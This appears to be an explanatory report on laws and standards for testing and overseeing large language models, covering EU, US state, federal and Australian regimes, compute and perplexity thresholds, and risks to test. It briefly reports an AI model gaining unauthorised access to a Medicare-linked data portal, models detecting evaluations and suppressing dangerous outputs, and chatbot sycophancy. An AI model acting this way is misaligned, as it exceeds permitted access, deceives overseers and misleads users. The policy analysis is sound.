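# Laws and Standards for Testing and Overseeing Widely Used Large Language Models

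## What testing and oversight of a language model involve

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text after being trained on a very large amount of it. People use LLMs to answer questions, draft documents and write software, and increasingly to take actions through other programs, such as sending messages or running code. A small number of companies train the most capable models, and many more build products on top of them. Since 2023, governments in China, Europe and the United States have made rules on how these companies must assess their models, what they must disclose about the results and when they must report accidents.

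Testing a language model means finding out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Oversight is broader and involves checking that companies do what the law or their own published promises require. Both depend on knowing who controls the model at a given time, which can change several times between the first training run and the product people use.

### From training run to product

The company that trains a model is its developer, or "provider" in EU law. A second company, such as a maker of accounting software, might want to use that model to offer its customers an assistant.

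The developer starts with pre-training. It collects text, much of it from the internet, and runs a procedure that has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right prediction more likely. The procedure repeats this over trillions of fragments. A copy of the weights is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model. Pre-training takes enormous computing power, and under several laws, whether a model is covered depends on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) went into it. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question with more questions.

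Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller set of examples, that turns this raw model into something people can use. The developer trains the model to imitate good answers, rewards answers that human or automated graders prefer, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Much of the manner that users recognise in a model, and most of its refusals, come from this stage. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the result is a different model from the raw one, even if the company sells both under the same name.

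A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It does not change the model's weights. The accounting firm's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only bookkeeping and to send legal questions to a human colleague. A new system prompt takes minutes to write and can noticeably change the model's behaviour.

The next stage is release, which takes two main forms. In a hosted service, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor the traffic, add filters, replace the model or withdraw it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the developer does the training and keeps the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model,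 fine-tune it or remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A law has to say which of these acts counts as release. The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, alter or copy a model, or combine it with other software. This covers both hosted services and open weights. It doesn't cover giving someone a model mainly for research or evaluation, so a developer can send a model to an outside tester without deploying it. A company's own use of its model also falls outside the definition because no third party is involved, although the Act deals with the risks of internal use separately.

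Last, the accounting firm builds its product. It writes the system prompt, connects the model to its customers' ledgers and perhaps lets the model file forms. This makes the firm a deployer. If it also fine-tunes the model, which changes the weights, it is a modifier too, and laws differ on whether it then takes on a developer's duties.

The customer therefore uses a system that combines one company's weights with another's instructions and software connections, and possibly fine-tuning by either. The developer's tests before release covered only part of that combination. On a hosted service, the developer may later replace the weights with new ones that the accounting firm never examined. With open weights, the firm decides when its copy changes, and the developer may never learn of the change.

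### Evaluations, audits, standards and statutes

An evaluation is a test in which the tester gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results. To find out whether a model could help a novice handle a dangerous pathogen, testers might ask it questions written by specialists and have specialists mark the answers. To measure hacking ability, they might place it in a simulated computer network and count the machines it breaks into. Other evaluations test for tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task. Each result describes the model as tested, with a particular set of weights, system prompt and tools.

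An audit is an outside check of whether a company meets stated requirements, based mostly on documents, records and interviews. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI assessors (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Illinois Act is more detailed, though an auditor could meet its requirements without running the model. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain how the audit was done.

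A good audit result does not mean that a model is safe, since a company with undemanding rules can pass by following them, whatever its model is capable of. A model may also do well in every test while the company behind it keeps poor records and has nobody clearly in charge of safety.

Public debate often confuses testing models with auditing companies' compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying models or systems. Proposals covered by the term can differ a great deal. Australia's government plans to make companies allow independent evaluation of their models, while Illinois will make them undergo independent audits of their compliance. Either could fairly be described as mandatory outside assessment.

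California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that the state designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill described them as "effectively super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. This role places IVOs between ordinary compliance auditors and evaluators.

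A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something. A standard for evaluating a model might specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, and what score should cause concern. Standards bodies, government institutes and industry groups write these standards. A standard has legal force only when a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it sets out who has which duties, who enforces them, and the penalties for breaking them.

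In principle, the statute sets the duty, the standard specifies how to meet it, and the assessor checks whether the company has done so. In Illinois, for example, the Act requires large developers, from January 1, 2028, to publish and comply with a safety framework, meaning written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the state Attorney General can sue over violations. The Act covers the duty and the assessor in some detail, but it names no particular test or pass mark. For the standard, it refers mostly to documents that others have written or have yet to write.

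As a stopgap, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, which developers can sign and use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. However, *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has not specified which evaluation methods would satisfy the law.

### The main regimes in December 2026

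Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models, which these laws define as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's SB 53, in September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties, and the Governor of California (2025) stressed its whistleblower protections and civil penalties. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit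 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, after California and New York, and its law largely copies theirs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the definitions of a covered model and a large developer materially identical across the three states. The main addition in Illinois is an annual audit. California and New York don't require one, only that a large developer describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork of state laws, though the core duties are so far fairly uniform across the three states.

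California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws about the assessors. SB 813 sets up a process for designating IVOs. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law expressly states that developers need not engage an IVO. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and will bar anyone not on it from selling covered audits, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028, but California has until January 2029 to open its register, so the earliest mandatory audits of frontier developers may take place before any state has a working list of people qualified to do them.

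Under a June 2026 federal executive order, developers may submit a new model for government review before release. Mills notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, and Massachusetts legislators have proposed a provision of their own.

Australia has announced mandatory evaluation but has not legislated for it. In July 2026 the government promised national standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, and *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (Sinha and Maguire, 2026) reported that a bill would come in early 2027. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese outlined the bill's contents, including a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026).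 EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted the same day that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. The title of *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) suggests that a law is already in force, but the article expects legislation in early 2027.

| Regime | Status and start date | Main content |
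|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; duties from August 2, 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 | Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and document the results |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework; all frontier developers publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
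| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027; criteria for IVOs due by January 1, 2028 | The state designates independent verification organizations, which developers may use or ignore |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 9, 2026; register due by January 1, 2029 | From 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered AI audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties close to California's, plus registration of large developers and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports |
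| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Duties close to New York's, plus a yearly independent compliance audit of large developers |
| US executive order on frontier AI | Signed June 2026 | Voluntary government review of new models before release |
| China, Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Took effect August 15, 2023 | Public services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator |
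| Australia, planned standards for frontier AI companies | Announced November 10, 2026; legislation expected in 2027 | Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of models, maintain security controls and notify the government of incidents |

The regimes differ in what they cover. China's measures cover services that the public can use, and they apply to small providers as well as large ones if the service can sway opinion. The American state laws apply to developers of very large models and concern catastrophes, which Illinois defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The EU's rules cover general-purpose models more broadly but reserve the testing duties for those with systemic risk. An ordinary chatbot that gives bad medical advice could therefore raise questions under one regime but not another.

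### Why outsiders should test, and why the law might wait

The basic reason for outside testing is that developers now largely assess themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer decides which capabilities would be alarming, tests for them, judges whether its safeguards are adequate and writes the public summary. One rationale for this arrangement is that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out. The law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. But verification requires someone able to do it, and a company that finds a dangerous capability in its own model a week before launch has a financial reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. The Center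 for Democracy and Technology expects third-party assessment to reduce such conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that an internal team may lack. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as part of a broader shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to demonstrate that the processes work.

Australia's plans grew out of a case in which the government relied on a company's own account of what its model had done. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI had reported the breach. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The episode supports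 compulsory reporting more than compulsory testing, because nothing in these accounts shows that an outside evaluator would have caught the behaviour beforehand.

The basic objection to writing tests into law is that the science of testing may be too young. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is sympathetic to outside assessment, concedes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. It adds that experts agree little on which risks matter most or how they would arise, and that it is hard to predict the settings in which people will use a model. Mills reports that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research have found that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and suppress dangerous outputs. Tests also become outdated quickly, because models improve until the questions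 are too easy to distinguish between them. If a legislature wrote a specific test into law today, companies could spend money for years on a test that no longer measures anything. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

This objection is strong against a statute that prescribes a particular test or a passing score. It is much weaker against a duty to let outsiders examine a model, or to publish what they find, because neither assumes that the testing method is settled. Measurement is also difficult in the developer's own tests, since a model that can recognise an outsider's evaluation may well recognise an internal one. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which premature rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay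 may leave society exposed to serious harm. They answer that disclosure laws such as SB 53 can generate the evidence needed for better rules.

American legislators have so far been cautious, letting developers choose the tests and danger thresholds. An outside assessor therefore has little to measure a company against except the company's own rules. The first Illinois audits should provide a good deal of evidence about whether developers keep their promises, but less about whether those promises were strict enough.

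## Deciding which models and companies the law covers

A testing law has to separate the few models that might need outside scrutiny from the thousands that students, hobbyists and ordinary businesses train or adapt. Legislators can use five main criteria: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, the model's number of users, and its capabilities. Capabilities are closest to what these laws are about, but nobody knows them until someone has tested the model, so a law based on them alone could not easily establish who has to run the tests. The other four criteria don't measure danger, but companies can get them more or less directly from their own records.

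### Training compute

The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, and the EU uses two lower thresholds. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack, a technology news site, reported at the time that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 that might qualify. Providers of these models mainly have to supply documentation. They must also test a model if its training took more than 10^25 operations, because the AI Act presumes that such a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence about its model.

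A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Many recent models use only some of their weights on any one token, so for these models the formula counts only the active parameters.

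Consider a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 4% below the American threshold. If the developer then uses 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the part of fine-tuning that rewards the model for good answers, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the American state laws apply. The Illinois General Assembly's definition counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the same rule in California. Fine-tuning by another company is a harder case because someone has to decide which company's total includes it.

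Compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer has to budget for it, and so normally knows before training starts whether it will exceed the threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer to include a company that has started training and intends to use that much computing power, even if it hasn't yet. Outsiders can also roughly estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed in practice, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost roughly $140 million, which very few startups could afford.

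### Revenue and development spending

The state laws add a second test, based on the company's revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must have a safety framework and, in Illinois, undergo the yearly audit.

The revenue test mostly concerns whether a company can afford to comply. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 says legislators first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September 2025 they had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that a later Assembly analysis attributes to concerns from the bill's opponents. The figure is therefore partly a result of bargaining and shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the revenue at which a company's models become dangerous.

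A revenue threshold can also select the wrong companies. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a very capable model before selling anything would not count as large, but a retailer with $600 million in sales that trained one model above 10^26 operations would.

Laws can also use spending on AI to decide what they cover. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in favor of the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, instead counts a company's total AI spending, including money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whatever the accounting treatment. The bill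 keeps the 10^26 threshold for models and sorts their developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, so the spending test mostly determines which companies fall in the lower tier. But a company has to meet both tests, so the laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell would still escape the large tier, as it does under the state laws. A company that had spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion would fall in the lower tier and avoid the outside risk assessment that the bill requires only of very large developers. Replacing "and" with "or" would close both gaps, but it would also cover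 companies with large revenues and modest AI programs.

The bill improves on state laws by determining a company's tier on the first day of each month, while state laws use the previous calendar year. A developer whose sales rose sharply in February 2027 would not count as large under state law until January 2028.

| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
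| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 operations (Commission guidelines) | None | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports |
| California, New York and Illinois, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | None | Transparency reports, incident reports |
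| The same states, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Safety framework; yearly audit in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verification organization as well |

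A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics fear a "regulatory cliff", with developers holding training runs just under 10^26 operations or structuring their businesses to avoid the revenue line. The rule on affiliates addresses the simplest way to avoid the revenue line, which is to put the model in a small subsidiary, but limiting training runs is harder to prevent. In the worked example, the developer could stay outside the American laws by limiting reinforcement learning to 3 × 10^24 operations. A company might well cut its training budget by a few percent to avoid writing a report, though it is unlikely to give up a major advance in capability.

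### How compute thresholds miss

A more serious problem is that the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. If better methods halve it every year, another developer could match a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today with 8 × 10^25 next year, and would have no obligations under the state laws for that model.

Some highly capable models already seem to fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models mostly used no more than that, and often considerably less, even including reinforcement learning. A reply notes that the statement concerns most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest ones may still have exceeded the threshold. If even one did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer. But developers owe a transparency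 report for each frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold could be among the most capable in the world and need no report. Under the Illinois Act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving such models. The EU's lower threshold would cover many more of them.

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The American definitions count the developer's operations on the student and on any model it was built from, but they do not clearly count the operations that trained a separate teacher. The recitals of the EU Act include computing used to generate synthetic training data, which should cover producing the teacher's answers, though perhaps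 not training the teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The definition New York finally adopted matches California's and has no such clause.

Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model, so no single threshold will correctly sort models by both their catastrophic risk and the harm from bad advice given at scale. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. It could run on hundreds of millions of phones and give advice about medicines and debts, yet its developer would have to provide only some documentation in the EU and would have no duties under the American frontier laws. Another company might train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and let only a few dozen of its own researchers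 use it. This larger model could be the greater worry for the catastrophes that the American laws address, since one user is enough to misuse it and it might cause harm without any user. The small model matters more for bad advice repeated millions of times.

### What "widely used" would mean

A law concerned with everyday harms would need a threshold based on use, and European law offers precedents. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 operations. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

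The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses a simpler test. Its heaviest duties, including yearly independent audits, apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million such users in the six months to September 2025.

These numbers measure different things. Suppose an accounting firm builds an assistant on a developer's model and sells it to 3,000 businesses, each with 20 employees who use it. The developer may have only one registered business user, the accounting firm, while 60,000 people depend on the model. A count of monthly users would include them only if it covered other companies' products built on the model. The Digital Services Act does not do this because it counts users of a service. Even a diligent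 developer of an open-weight model could not supply the number. Downloads are a poor substitute because a single download can serve a million people or go unused.

A threshold based on a model's own users also can't require testing before release, because the model has no users yet. A workable rule would probably be based on the developer's existing reach. If its models together had more than, say, 45 million monthly users, including those who come through deployers, the developer would have to test any new model it meant to offer them before release. A newcomer whose model spread unexpectedly would get a grace period and then have to test the model already in use. Deployers would have to report user numbers to the developer, which they may resist for commercial reasons, and the counts would be rough. But the counts need only be accurate to an order of magnitude, and a company near the threshold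 could assume that it is covered.

China's test is whether a service can influence public opinion. The test has no numerical threshold, but the regulator has to decide what counts as being able to do so.

### Capability and the perplexity proposal

The remaining option is to measure capability. The EU Act does this in principle, because the legal question is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. In practice, a regulator would need a test that is cheap and hard to manipulate, with results that can be compared between companies. OpenAI suggested one in November 2026.

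Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it is reading. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

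GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *Perplexity and Intelligence* therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported a broader request from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on November 30. They asked laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required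 before each step up.

This was a proposal for pacing development. Nobody offered it as a test for which companies a statute should cover, but it could serve as one, and it would fix part of the problem with using compute. Loss measures the result of training rather than the input, so it will fall if a laboratory learns to train twice as efficiently, even though the laboratory's compute may stay under the threshold.

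Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but named three drawbacks to using loss as a limit (summarised by the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, and developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. A limit would also push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

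Results from five models illustrate the first drawback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, which suggests that it is more capable, but it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. A loss threshold of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3.

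In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores rose about 52% as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

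Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any fixed limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. A regulator would also need to test every model on the same passages, which no developer had trained on, because differences in the evaluation text would still distort the comparison.

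These objections are stronger against using perplexity as a cap than as a trigger for coverage. A cap that stops development gives companies a strong reason to manipulate the number, while a trigger would only require some testing and paperwork. A statute could cover a model if it exceeded a compute threshold or fell below a loss threshold. The compute threshold would count reinforcement learning, which loss ignores, and the loss threshold would cover models that needed less compute because their pre-training was more efficient. A model like o3 might still meet neither condition if its training used little enough compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, takes a similar position, calling perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures needed. According to oaoage, Anthropic would track overall capability, the ability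 to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each of these would need an agreed test before a statute could rely on it.

### Who may move the line

Whatever criterion a law uses, its threshold will need revision. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier. This "scope creep", as Orrick describes it, is a reason to raise the threshold. But more efficient training makes models below the threshold more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it.

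The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold through delegated acts, without new legislation, and it can designate individual models that fall below it. California's arrangement is weaker because the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, which only the Legislature can act on. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced that power with the recommendations. The first are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statute, the department must consider whether companies can determine in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, but perplexity is currently hard for outsiders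 to verify. Illinois will also rely on recommendations, in yearly reports that start in 2029.

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. But an Under Secretary who found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress to include them. The revenue and spending tests already do much to protect small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, which legislators may want. It would be safer to let the official raise or lower the compute threshold and restrict only changes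 to the company tests.

The bill could also affect state law. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's department must align its recommendations with a definition adopted in federal law, as long as doing so is consistent with the statute's purposes. A federal threshold that could only rise might therefore raise California's too.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which the Governor of California released on November 18, recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would abolish the size thresholds. But the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the Governor may have a narrower group in mind. If the baseline did apply to every company,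 it would have to be light enough for a two-person startup to meet, and the Legislature would still need a threshold for stricter requirements.

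## Choosing the risks to test and the standard to meet

After deciding which companies to cover, a legislature has to choose which harms they must test for and what results are good enough. These choices depend on each other, because a 90% success rate might be acceptable for answering awkward questions tactfully but is too low for refusing requests for help with a nerve agent.

### Catastrophic risk

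The American state laws deal with catastrophes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the definition that the Illinois General Assembly adopted, the risk must also be foreseeable, the model must contribute materially to the harm, and the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
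- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. Testers therefore need to compare the model with those other sources as well as score its answers. They might give one group of novices the model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and compare how far each group gets on a weapons-related task. If both groups do equally well, the model has added little, even if its answers look alarming.

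The Illinois list seems to leave a gap for hacking. If a criminal supervised a model at every step of an attack that did $2 billion in damage, the attack would have had human oversight, and the item on weapons doesn't mention cyber weapons. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would close this gap because its item on weapons includes cyber weapons and covers any assistance that is not publicly available, whether or not it is expert-level.

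The EU's voluntary code of practice has a similar list with one addition. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different set, quoted in a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

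### Everyday harm

Suppose a popular chatbot gives wrong advice about combining medicines, and one user in 500,000 dies each year as a result. With 300 million users, that is 600 deaths a year, 12 times the 50 in the Illinois definition. None would count under that definition, because each death is a separate incident and bad medical advice is not on the list.

The right test depends on the harm. To test medical advice, doctors can grade the model's answers to realistic questions. To test how a model responds to people in crisis, testers have to simulate long conversations, because a model that responds well to one message about suicide may respond worse after an hour of sympathetic talk. Bias rarely shows in a single answer, so a tester might submit hundreds of job applications in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the scores.

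Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is probably the least familiar of these harms. It arises partly because fine-tuning rewards the answers people prefer, and people often prefer to be told they are right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California chatbot bill, cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single flattering exchange, participants were less willing to take responsibility or resolve a quarrel, and more convinced they had been right.

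The study also found that people trusted the flattering models more and were more eager to use them again. This makes flattery a better candidate for regulation than many other faults. Customers who catch a chatbot inventing facts may switch to a competitor, but they have little reason to leave one that keeps agreeing with them.

### A chatbot law and its limits

California's SB 1119 is the clearest American example of a law that requires both assessment and audits for everyday harm. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with support from OpenAI (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive'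 social media*).

The law covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and some other products. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that offers such a chatbot to children must assess its risks before releasing a new or substantially modified version, starting on July 1, 2027. The assessment must address four kinds of harm to a child:

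- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm;
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The company must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks (tests that anyone can run), it must justify not running others. This wording implies that the company will run tests but doesn't list any.

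The law is more specific about what the chatbot must not do. Companies have to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output, such as encouraging self-harm, diagnosing a child's illness (unless the product is a regulated medical device), simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and using praise or flattery disproportionate to the context. By January 1, 2029, and every two years after, an independent auditor must report on whether the company has followed the law. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. The report covers the company's policies and the tests the company ran on its safeguards, so the auditor doesn't have to test the chatbot.

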